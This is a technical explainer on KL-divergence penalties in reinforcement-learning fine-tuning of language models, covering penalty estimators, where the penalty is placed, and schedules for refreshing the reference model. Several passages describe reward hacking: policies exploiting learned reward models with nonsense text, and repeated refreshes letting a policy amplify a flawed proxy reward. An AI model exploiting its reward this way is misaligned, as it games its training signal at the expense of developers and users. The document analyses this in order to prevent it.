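The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative proportions, and an answer the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that $R - \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every answer at this optimum. If one answer had a higher value than the others, the policy could still improve by giving it more probability.

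Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Penalty strength β | Multiplier for a correct answer | Probability of a correct answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | Over 99.99% |

Without a penalty, the optimum is 100%, and clipping affects only how quickly the policy gets there. The penalty changes the optimum. The table also shows that the result is sensitive to β, so a good value is hard to guess.

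Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 were the first to train language models this way, avoided guessing β by choosing a target divergence and letting the software adjust β. Under their rule, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 10*, each update changes β by a tenth of the divergence's relative error from the target. The error is capped at 20%, so β changes by at most 2% per update and takes about 35 updates to double if the divergence stays well above the target. Lambert says developers now mostly use a small fixed β or no penalty.

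### Why stay close to the starting model?

One reason is that a learned reward model is most reliable on text like the answers in the human comparisons it was trained on. On other text, it can give high scores to nonsense. Lambert lists typical symptoms of excessive optimisation, including repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters.

The penalty lowers the reward for such text because the reference model rarely produces it. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the current policy gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is 8.5 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.43 from the reward for choosing that token. This discourages the policy from exploiting errors far from the reference model, although it can still exploit errors nearby.

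The other reason for the penalty is to preserve fluency and skills that the reward does not measure. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives no credit for readable reasoning or for still being able to translate French. Lambert describes experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the divergence between the starting and trained models explained 96% of the variation in how much models forgot earlier tasks. They measured the divergence only on the new task, so developers can estimate forgetting without retesting every old skill.

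That correlation does not show that a penalty is enough to prevent forgetting. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, had a KL penalty in its reward, but its developers still mixed in training on ordinary text to recover lost performance on standard language tests.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

In classic PPO for language models, the software subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at every token and treats the result as a fixed number. The penalty passes through advantage estimation like any other reward, so a token's advantage also depends on the penalties for later tokens.

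GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed so that training minimises it. The advantages are then calculated from the task reward alone, and the penalty has its own gradient. Clipping does not apply to the penalty, and its gradient can move a token's probability back towards the reference model's even when the token's advantage is zero.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company that introduced GRPO, gives a reason for this choice. A penalty in the reward adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it may discourage long ones. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.05. The penalty is then 0.25 for an answer of 500 tokens but 5 for one of 10,000 tokens, which is five times the reward for being correct. A short wrong answer would score better than a long correct one. This matters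 for a model like R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that learned to solve harder problems by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Long answers contribute more to the penalty because the divergence between two models over whole answers is the sum of their divergences at each token. This effect comes from the penalised objective, not from a mistake in PPO. A loss that averages over tokens removes it by changing the objective. A small β also reduces it. At DeepSeek's value of 0.001, the penalty on the 10,000-token answer would be only 0.1.

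DeepSeek's experiment does not settle the question either, because GRPO and PPO differ in how they estimate advantages as well as in where they apply the penalty. GRPO beat PPO on mathematics problems at PPO's default setting of λ = 0.95, but PPO nearly caught up at λ = 1.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence over every possible answer, so training estimates it from the tokens that the policy samples. The usual estimators, called K1, K2 and K3, come from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. Each uses the ratio $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token.

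The table applies them to the earlier toy policy, which chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a reference model that gives each token 50%. The last column is the average gradient with respect to the policy's single weight when software differentiates the estimate directly.

| Estimator | Formula | Value for the 90% token | Value for the 10% token | Average value | Average gradient |
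|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log u$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| K2 | $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| K3 | $u - 1 - \log u$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Exact KL divergence | | | | 0.37 | 0.20 |

K1 and K3 are unbiased, meaning each averages to the true divergence. K1 is noisy and can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. K3 is never negative and is much less noisy when the two models are close. If the policy's probabilities were 55% and 45%, K1 would typically miss the true value of 0.005 nats by about 0.1, and K3 by less than 0.001. At 90% and 10%, K3 is at least as noisy as K1.

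The biased estimator K2 has the right gradient, but neither unbiased estimator does. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing a weight changes both the log-ratio of each token and how often the policy samples that token. Differentiating a sampled estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio.

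For K1, the missing part is the whole gradient. A small increase in the toy policy's weight raises the log-ratio of the common token by 0.1 per unit and lowers that of the rare token by 0.9. The policy samples them 90% and 10% of the time, so the two changes cancel on average. The same happens with any policy, because its probabilities add up to 1. Using K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training but no penalty on average.

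K3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference model, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Tang and Munos call this pull incidental, because it comes entirely from the $u-1$ that K3 adds to reduce noise. The opposite order also has a different optimum. For the problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, it would allow a success rate of 70% at β = 0.3, compared with 22% for the usual order, and 90% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.6%. The same β can therefore allow quite different success rates in two programs that implement the penalty differently.

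Putting K1 in the reward gives the right gradient for a single token choice, because the policy gradient accounts for how often the policy samples each token. It also works for whole answers, because it counts later penalties against the earlier tokens that led to them. For example, a token that starts a sentence in another language may incur a small penalty but lead to text that the reference model would never produce. The usual token-by-token loss ignores those later penalties when updating the first token, even with K2.

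*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives another unbiased estimate of the gradient. This estimate is less noisy because it uses the full distribution over next tokens at each position, not just the token that the policy sampled.

All of this assumes that the answers are sampled from the current policy. In a small test by Tang and colleagues, where the answers came from the reference model instead, the usual penalised policy gradient did not reach the optimum.

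### Does the choice of estimator matter in practice?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with fresh data, using β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
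| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | That of the opposite order, token by token | Stable |

The toy policy suggests why K3 fails when used in the reward. The penalty is 0.14 for the common token and 2.39 for the rare one, so it trains the policy to choose the rare token less often. But that token is already rarer under the policy than under the reference model, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

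Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of its training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the improvements were 16% and 4%.

This is a good argument for K1 in the reward, with two reservations. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two estimators, and smaller values of β scored higher, so K3 may have scored lower partly because it pulled the policy more strongly towards the reference model. The answers were also at most 1,024 tokens long, which is too short to test DeepSeek's concern about long reasoning.

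### Is the penalty needed with rule-based rewards?

Rule-based rewards reduce the need to keep the policy on familiar text. A program that compares an answer with a known solution applies the same test however far the policy has moved. The program can still make mistakes, but Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every answer. For a model with seven billion weights, this frees 14 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

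The model still needs to keep its other skills, but reinforcement learning may already help with that. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it tends to reach solutions closer to the starting model than supervised training does for the same performance on the new task. Lambert also shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million answers, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then levelled off into fluctuations. This is only one run, but it shows that drift does not always keep growing when there is no penalty.

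Shah and colleagues' results on fresh data also support a weak penalty. Raising β lowered scores on mathematics and the college science questions, so a stronger penalty did not protect those other skills.

Their results on stale data favour keeping a penalty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with an asynchronous system at three levels of staleness. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They saw the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

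The final version of TMax, a method for training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, uses no penalty (β = 0). Lambert, who worked on it, says this is because a small penalty lowered the reward, although it made collapses less severe.

These findings are compatible. The penalty made training steadier in both cases, but the TMax developers decided that its drawbacks outweighed this benefit. They also had other protection against instability, since they used DPPO and kept the model's output layer at 32-bit precision to reduce the mismatch between sampler and trainer (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Tmax*).

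Lambert argues that in long tasks with many tool calls, the main danger is a gap between the current policy and the sampler, rather than distance from the starting model. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew once tasks took more than ten. If he is right, the penalty in the asynchronous runs may have helped mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far from the older policy that generated its data. Limiting that gap directly might then have worked as well with fewer drawbacks, but neither set of experiments compared the two approaches.

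DeepSeek-R1 took a middle position, keeping the penalty but setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. With β that small, the reward for a correct answer could offset the penalty on up to 1,000 nats of divergence under the standard objective. The penalty also did not keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero, trained with the same β, occasionally mixed English and Chinese within an answer, and DeepSeek added a separate reward for consistent language use when training R1.

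### What open models do in 2026

*GLM-5* (2026) drops the penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning. It gives faster improvement as the reason, but its account of that stage includes no comparison with and without the penalty. It keeps GRPO with clip-higher and adds a check for mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. A token has no effect on the update if the trainer's probability for it is more than twice or less than half the sampler's.

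A later stage of GLM-5's training also included learned reward models, where the usual case for a KL penalty is stronger. The report describes no such penalty for that stage. Instead, the developers combined rules, reward models and model judges, partly because reward models alone are easier to exploit.

They did find that training on one goal after another eroded earlier skills. Their remedy was a final stage of distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier versions. The model writes an answer, and each token's advantage is

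$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where the teacher is the finished model from an earlier stage. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the current policy gives it 10%, the advantage is +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. This is K1 with its sign reversed and the teacher as the reference model. GLM-5's developers therefore removed the pull towards an earlier model while it was learning to reason, then used a similar pull afterwards to recover what it had lost.

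Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 and its successors up to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. But he writes in his textbook that most implementations of training on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

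## Why do some runs refresh the reference model, and does it steady training?

Developers refresh the reference model because a fixed one can restrict the policy too much after it has learned something useful. Once the current policy becomes the new reference, the accumulated penalty drops to zero and the policy can keep changing. Several teams report better or steadier training with a moving reference, but most also changed other parts of training at the same time. The clearest comparison between moving and fixed references comes from methods that learn from stored answers rather than through reinforcement learning.

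### How a fixed reference holds the policy back

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.3, the best policy under the penalised objective solves the problem 22% of the time. Training stalls there because any further improvement would add more penalty than reward.

If the developers refresh the reference at that point, the penalty returns to zero, and the same β lets the odds of a correct answer grow by another factor of 28. The best policy then solves the problem 89% of the time. A second refresh would raise this to 99.6%, which a fixed reference would also allow if β were a third as large.

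Developers could therefore reach the same optimum by setting β lower from the start. The argument for refreshing is that, with a higher β, it keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself throughout training, whereas a low β restrains the policy only weakly. Refreshing also helps if developers have set β too high.

### Three refresh schedules

Let θ stand for the weights of the current policy and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model.

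| Schedule | When the reference changes | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every $N$ steps | $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta$ |
| Triggered | When test scores stall or fall, or the KL divergence jumps | $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta$ |
| Moving average | After every step | $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \mu\,\theta$ |

The share μ lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 0 the reference never changes, and at μ = 1 it always equals the current policy. Some papers give the share of the current policy that goes into the average, and others give the share of the old reference that stays, so a setting of 0.99 can mean that the reference follows the current policy closely or that it changes very slowly.

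If the reference model is refreshed every 400 steps, it is 200 steps old on average and 400 at most. A moving average with μ = 0.005 has about the same average age. A full refresh removes the whole penalty at once, and the penalty then builds up again, but a moving average changes the penalty gradually.

A full refresh can also do harm if the policy has just deteriorated, because the damaged version becomes the new reference and the penalty then hinders recovery. The risk is greater when falling scores trigger the refresh, so developers need a snapshot from before the fall. A moving average is less sensitive to timing. At μ = 0.01, if the policy began to deteriorate ten steps ago, the versions since then make up less than 10% of the reference.

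Averaging the weights of the reference and the current policy works because the two start out identical and stay fairly close. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model. A moving average also needs no more memory than a fixed reference, since the software updates the existing copy.

### DeepSeek's refresh every 400 steps

DeepSeek was already using scheduled refreshes before R1. In the 2024 DeepSeekMath report, which introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues described an iterative version. At the start of each round, the developers copy the current policy into the reference model, and at the end they train the reward model further on answers from the latest policy. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved, mostly in the first round. But the reward model changed along with the reference, so the results do not show what the refresh contributed.

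*DeepSeek-R1* reports a simpler schedule for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps with the reference model refreshed every 400 steps. The reference therefore changed 25 times before the end of the run.

The old policy changed much more often than the reference model. The software generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 minibatches, each used for one training step. The old policy therefore changed every 16 steps, and the reference model every 25 batches. From step 10,000 onwards, clipping compared the current policy with a version at most 16 steps old, and the penalty compared it with the version from step 10,000. Neither clipping nor the penalty measured how far the policy had moved from the model at the start of training.

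*DeepSeek-R1* explains in its supplement that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that DeepSeek refreshed the reference to balance exploration against stable training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. A strong penalty towards the starting model would have discouraged such large changes in behaviour.

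Neither the main text nor the supplement's comparison of GRPO with PPO gives results for a fixed reference, so R1-Zero's success shows only that long training can work with refreshes. The choice of reference may not have mattered much, because β was only 0.001. DeepSeek used the K3 estimator in the loss, which adds a term with weight $\beta(u-1)$ to the gradient for each sampled token, where $u$ is again the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. If the token has become more likely since the last refresh, $u$ is between 0 and 1, so the penalty pushes its probability back down with a weight of at most 0.001 in size. By comparison, the advantages that drive learning are +1 and −1 in a group where half the answers are correct.

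Clipping was equally loose in the first stage of training R1, which kept the 400-step refresh. With ε = 10, clipping takes effect on a good token only when the token has become 11 times as likely as under the old policy. It never applies to bad tokens, because their lower limit is −9 and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. According to the report, a lower ε cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

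R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. DeepSeek used rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It therefore did not rely on the penalty alone to prevent reward hacking.

### Refreshing to prevent collapse

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) refreshed the reference model at a fixed interval for a different reason. They wanted models to reach correct answers with less reasoning, so they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount once for every reasoning token. With a discount of 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.90 after 100 reasoning tokens and 0.82 after 200.

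A policy trained to be concise may learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Ayoub and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep each change small, and refreshed the reference model so that the policy could keep getting more concise throughout the run. Their penalty works like a trust region that moves with the policy, although they refresh the reference much less often than PPO updates its old policy.

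With the discount, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its accuracy of 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while its average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also kept its accuracy, with answers 13% shorter. These figures are averages over three training runs, each tested ten times.

These experiments do not test the effect of refreshing the reference model, because it was refreshed in the same way with and without a discount. Ayoub and colleagues chose the refresh interval and β that gave the highest accuracy without a discount, then used the same values with one. They do not report how accuracy varied with the interval or how a fixed reference performed. Refreshing may have helped to prevent collapse, but a fixed reference might have prevented it just as well.

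### NVIDIA's refreshes after training stalled

The best-known triggered refreshes come from NVIDIA. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They split the training into eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours in total. They used GRPO with clip-higher and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001.

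Some other teams had dropped the penalty, arguing that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason. Liu and colleagues replied that this mostly applied to base models without further training. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, so moving away from it carried more risk. In a test without clip-higher, entropy also fell more slowly with the small penalty than with none.

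The ProRL paper reports that, as training continued, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. The researchers responded with a "hard reset", which copies a recent version of the policy into the reference model and clears the optimiser's state. They did this when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden rise in KL divergence.

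The first of these resets gives the most useful evidence. Towards the end of Run 1, training became unstable and validation scores fell. When the researchers extended the run without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. Run 2 began with a hard reset but otherwise kept the same set-up, and its validation scores continued to improve. The comparison is direct, but it includes only one run of each kind.

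Changing the reference and resetting the optimiser together does not show whether the new reference made the difference. The optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares, and uses both to set the next step. If training has just become unstable, those averages still include gradients from the unstable period, so clearing them could restore progress even with the old reference. Two more runs, one changing only the reference and the other clearing only the optimiser's averages, would have separated the effects.

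The penalty may also have been too weak to hold the policy back. NVIDIA used the same K3 estimator as DeepSeek, with a β ten times smaller. If a token's probability has doubled since the last refresh, $u$ is 0.5 and the penalty pulls it back with a weight of 0.00005, which is 20,000 times smaller than an advantage of 1. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the pushes from good and bad answers partly cancel while the penalty pulls more consistently, but the gap is still very large.

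The penalty can match the reward only on tokens that the policy now almost never samples. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the current policy gives it 0.005%. If the policy samples that token, $u$ is 10,000, the penalty's weight is about 1, and K3 adds nearly 10,000 nats to the measured divergence. A few such tokens could explain both a sudden jump in KL divergence and a penalty that briefly outweighs the reward. Refreshing the reference would remove both effects, since the new reference would give those tokens the same low probability as the policy does.

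The size of the KL term in the loss is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the policy. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so at the start of an update the reward term is close to zero even if its gradient is large, and almost any KL penalty would make up most of the loss. Comparing the gradients of the two terms would show more clearly whether the penalty was limiting changes to the policy.

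Later stages changed too much to isolate the effect of a reset:

| Run | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Hard reset, with the same set-up as Run 1 |
| 3 | Added instruction-following problems |
| 4 and 5 | Added a penalty for answers that did not end properly |
| 6 and 7 | Doubled the answers per prompt from 16 to 32, with two hard resets |
| 8 | Doubled the maximum length to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 answers per prompt |

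Across all eight runs, Liu and colleagues report gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often ignored. A lower sampling temperature makes answers less varied, and lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 early in training made training unstable and reduced accuracy on AIME 2024.

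*Scaling Up RL* therefore supports trying a restart from a good snapshot, with a new reference model and a fresh optimiser, when a long run stalls. It provides weaker evidence about why such a restart might help, and does not show that refreshing the reference model alone would have the same effect.

### A reference that moves at every step

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replaced the fixed reference model with an exponential moving average (EMA). They took the idea from deep Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns from its own predictions of future reward. Training on the network's latest predictions can be unstable, because every update also changes the targets it is learning to match. Q-learning systems therefore calculate the targets with a slowly changing copy of the network.

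To analyse the method, Zhang and Ba tracked the gap between the current policy's weights and the moving average. For one direction in the space of weights, the gap $d$ changes as follows:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\mu-a\beta f)\,d_t + a\,g$$

Here $a$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the reward's gradient in that direction. The number $f$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in that direction. At each step, the moving average closes a fraction μ of the gap, the KL penalty closes a fraction $a\beta f$, and the reward's gradient widens it.

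The gap stays under control only if the factor in front of $d_t$ lies between −1 and 1. For the most sensitive direction, this requires

$$a\beta f_{\max} < 2-\mu$$

With μ = 0.1, the limit is 1.9. If $a\beta f$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.4 and the gap settles smoothly. At 1.5, the factor is −0.6, so the policy overshoots the reference and swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. At 2, the factor is −1.1, so the swings grow.

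The condition shows how to keep the penalty itself from destabilising training, but not that a moving average is steadier than a fixed reference. A fixed reference corresponds to μ = 0 and has a slightly looser limit of 2. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps, a nearly constant gradient and a small gap between the two models. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the steps, so developers cannot put their learning rate directly into the formula.

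The same equation shows what the moving average changes. With a fixed reference, the gap grows until the penalty's pull cancels the reward's push, and the policy stops. With a moving average, the gap settles at

$$d = \frac{a\,g}{\mu + a\beta f}$$

and both models keep moving. If $a\beta f$ is 0.01 and μ is also 0.01, the policy continues at half the speed it would have without a penalty. If μ is 0.1, it continues at 91% of that speed. As long as the reward keeps pushing in the same direction, the penalty slows the policy down but never stops it.

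In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The improvement was much larger for a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Zhang and Ba report that it scored 45.8% on HotpotQA, where questions require information from more than one document, compared with 29.7% for GRPO. The average relative improvement over seven sets of questions was 35.6%. In the conference abstract, Zhang and Ba give slightly lower figures of 44.1% for HotpotQA and 33.3% for the average improvement.

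These headline results come from combining the moving average with a new estimate of the KL divergence, which is exact for the model's most probable tokens and uses a sample for the rest. Unlike K3, this estimate has the correct gradient for each token choice. The gain over GRPO could therefore come from either change or both.

Zhang and Ba also argue that with long answers and reliable rewards, a penalty in the loss works better than one in the reward. Shah and colleagues had found the reverse, but only with short answers. The best place for the penalty may depend on answer length, which makes it harder to compare moving references across papers that apply the penalty differently.

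### Changing only the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of refreshing the reference model. The researchers worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. Because DPO still uses a reference model, they could compare a fixed reference with one updated during training while keeping the rest of the method unchanged.

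DPO measures how much more the current policy favours the preferred answer than the reference model does:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}$$

The training signal from each pair is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\beta m})$. At the start, the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and this factor is 0.5. If β is 0.05 and $m$ grows to 40 nats, the factor falls to 0.12. Refreshing the reference sets $m$ back to 0, so the signal from that pair becomes about four times as strong.

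Gorbatovski and colleagues were concerned that during DPO training, the probabilities of both stored answers often fall, and the lost probability goes to texts that are not in the data. They suggested that this becomes harder to reverse as the signal fades, and that a refresh could help. They tested this on a small artificial problem, run 100 times with different random seeds. Ordinary DPO made sequences outside the data more likely, while moving-average updates and periodic full refreshes of the reference model both made them less likely.

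They then trained language models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation, using DPO and two related methods. For 500 test prompts, they used GPT-4 to compare the answers of models trained with a fixed reference and models trained with a moving one. The three model sizes, two tasks and three methods gave 18 comparisons for each type of update.

| Update | Models with 2.8 billion parameters | Larger models | Total |
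|---|---|---|---|
| Full refresh every 512 steps | Won 6 of 6 | Won 9 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
| Moving average, μ = 0.6 | Won 5 of 6 | Won 5 of 12 | 10 of 18 |

A win here means GPT-4 preferred the moving reference more often than the fixed one. The larger models are the fairer test, because the researchers tuned the interval and μ with DPO on the smallest model. On the larger models, full refreshes still did better than a fixed reference, though often by small margins, while the moving average did slightly worse.

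The value of μ may explain the weak result for the moving average. At μ = 0.6, the average age of the weights in the reference is less than one step, so the reference is nearly the same as the current policy and hardly restrains it. The full refresh, by contrast, left the reference unchanged for 512 steps at a time. These experiments compare a very fast average with a slow refresh, so they do not show that averaging is worse in general.

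An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ordinary DPO won 18.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, after adjustment for answer length. Updating the reference model by moving average raised this to 27.3%, and full refreshes raised it to 27.7%. A version that already followed instructions well gained only two to three points. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences between the experiments could have affected the comparison. They also refreshed every 32 steps here instead of every 512, so a good interval for one task may not suit another.

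In their last experiment, they tested whether refreshing the reference model is any better than lowering β. They trained the smallest dialogue model at several values of β, with fixed and moving references, and measured how far each version had moved from the starting model. GPT-4 then scored each version's answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the starting model, the two approaches scored about equally well. Further away, scores began to fall earlier with a fixed reference and reached a higher peak with a moving one.

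This is the best evidence here that refreshing can do more than weaken the penalty, because the models trained with a moving reference were better at the same distance from the starting model. But the result may not carry over to PPO or GRPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data and can learn new ways to exploit its reward. The experiments also measured answer quality rather than how often training collapsed, so they provide little evidence about whether refreshing makes training steadier.

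### Settings in a training library

TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that Ayoub and colleagues used, has settings for refreshing the reference. In its 2025 versions, `sync_ref_model` turns updates on, `ref_model_sync_steps` sets the number of steps between them, and `ref_model_mixup_alpha` sets the current policy's share in the updated reference, written μ above. Updates are off by default and have an effect only if `beta`, the penalty strength, is above zero.

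| Schedule | `ref_model_sync_steps` | `ref_model_mixup_alpha` |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh every 400 steps | 400 | 1.0 |
| Moving average with μ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Library defaults, once updates are on | 512 | 0.6 |

By default, the reference moves 60% of the way towards the current policy every 512 steps. These two settings worked best in the DPO experiments on dialogue and summarisation, but together they match neither of the schedules the researchers tested. A full refresh requires changing the share to 1 (100%).

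These settings do not include a way to trigger a refresh when scores stall. Developers can refresh the reference themselves by stopping the run and starting a new one from a saved snapshot, because the library normally copies the reference from the model a run starts with. The new run also starts with a fresh optimiser unless developers load the saved optimiser state. Someone who resumes an interrupted run by loading only the policy's weights can therefore refresh the reference and reset the optimiser by accident, and no setting will show that this happened.

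## What limit on drift remains after repeated refreshes?

If every round of training reaches its optimum, *n* rounds at penalty strength β end at the same policy as a single round at strength β/*n*. Each refresh therefore loosens the limit on drift from the starting model, and after enough refreshes the limit almost disappears. Real runs often drift less than this, mainly because each round stops before reaching its optimum.

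### How the rounds add up

A round here is the training between one refresh and the next. The best policy in the first round is the starting model $\pi_0$ with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled. That policy becomes the reference for the second round, which multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{R/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{R/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2R/\beta}, \qquad \dots \qquad \pi_n \propto \pi_0\,e^{nR/\beta}$$

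The ∝ sign omits the rescaling, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. Since $nR/\beta$ equals $R/(\beta/n)$, the last policy is also the optimum of one round with a fixed reference and strength $\beta/n$.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for *n* completed rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a strength of β/*k* for iteration *k*, but it numbers the starting model as iteration 1. At iteration *k*, training has completed only *k* − 1 rounds, so the strength should be β/(*k* − 1).

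The values of 1/β add up across rounds, even if β changes. Three rounds at β = 1.5 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.5. If β stays constant, the total has no upper limit. If β doubles every round, the total never exceeds twice the first round's 1/β, so endless refreshes constrain the policy at least as much as a single round at half the initial β.

### Three rounds with a flawed reward

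Suppose the starting model gives a flawed answer 10% of the time, the proxy reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for the alternative, and β is 0.5. Each completed round then multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Completed rounds | Equivalent β with a fixed reference | Probability of the flawed answer | KL divergence from the latest reference (nats) | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
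|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 2.15 |

The fourth column gives the divergence from the latest reference at the end of each round, just before the refresh. This divergence shrinks from round to round while the total drift grows. In the third round, the resulting penalty is only 0.04 of reward. If the divergence were measured from the starting model, the penalty would be 1.07, which is more than the reward available for the flawed answer. The three rounds' divergences sum to only 0.86 nats, because KL divergences for successive moves in the same direction add up to less than the divergence for the whole move.

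However many times the reference model is refreshed, the policy can at most give all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, keeping their original proportions to one another. Its divergence from the starting model then equals $\ln(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability that the starting model gave to those answers. In this example the maximum is 2.30 nats, and the divergence reaches 93% of that after three rounds.

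This gives little protection against rare flaws. If the starting model gives the flawed answer one time in a million, one round at β = 0.5 raises that to about seven in a million, but seven rounds raise it to 55%.

### Refreshing as mirror descent

Mirror descent is a family of optimisation methods in which each step maximises the estimated gain minus a penalty on distance from the current position. If the distance is the squared difference in weights, the step is an ordinary gradient step. If it is the KL divergence between policies, the step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, exactly as a completed round does.

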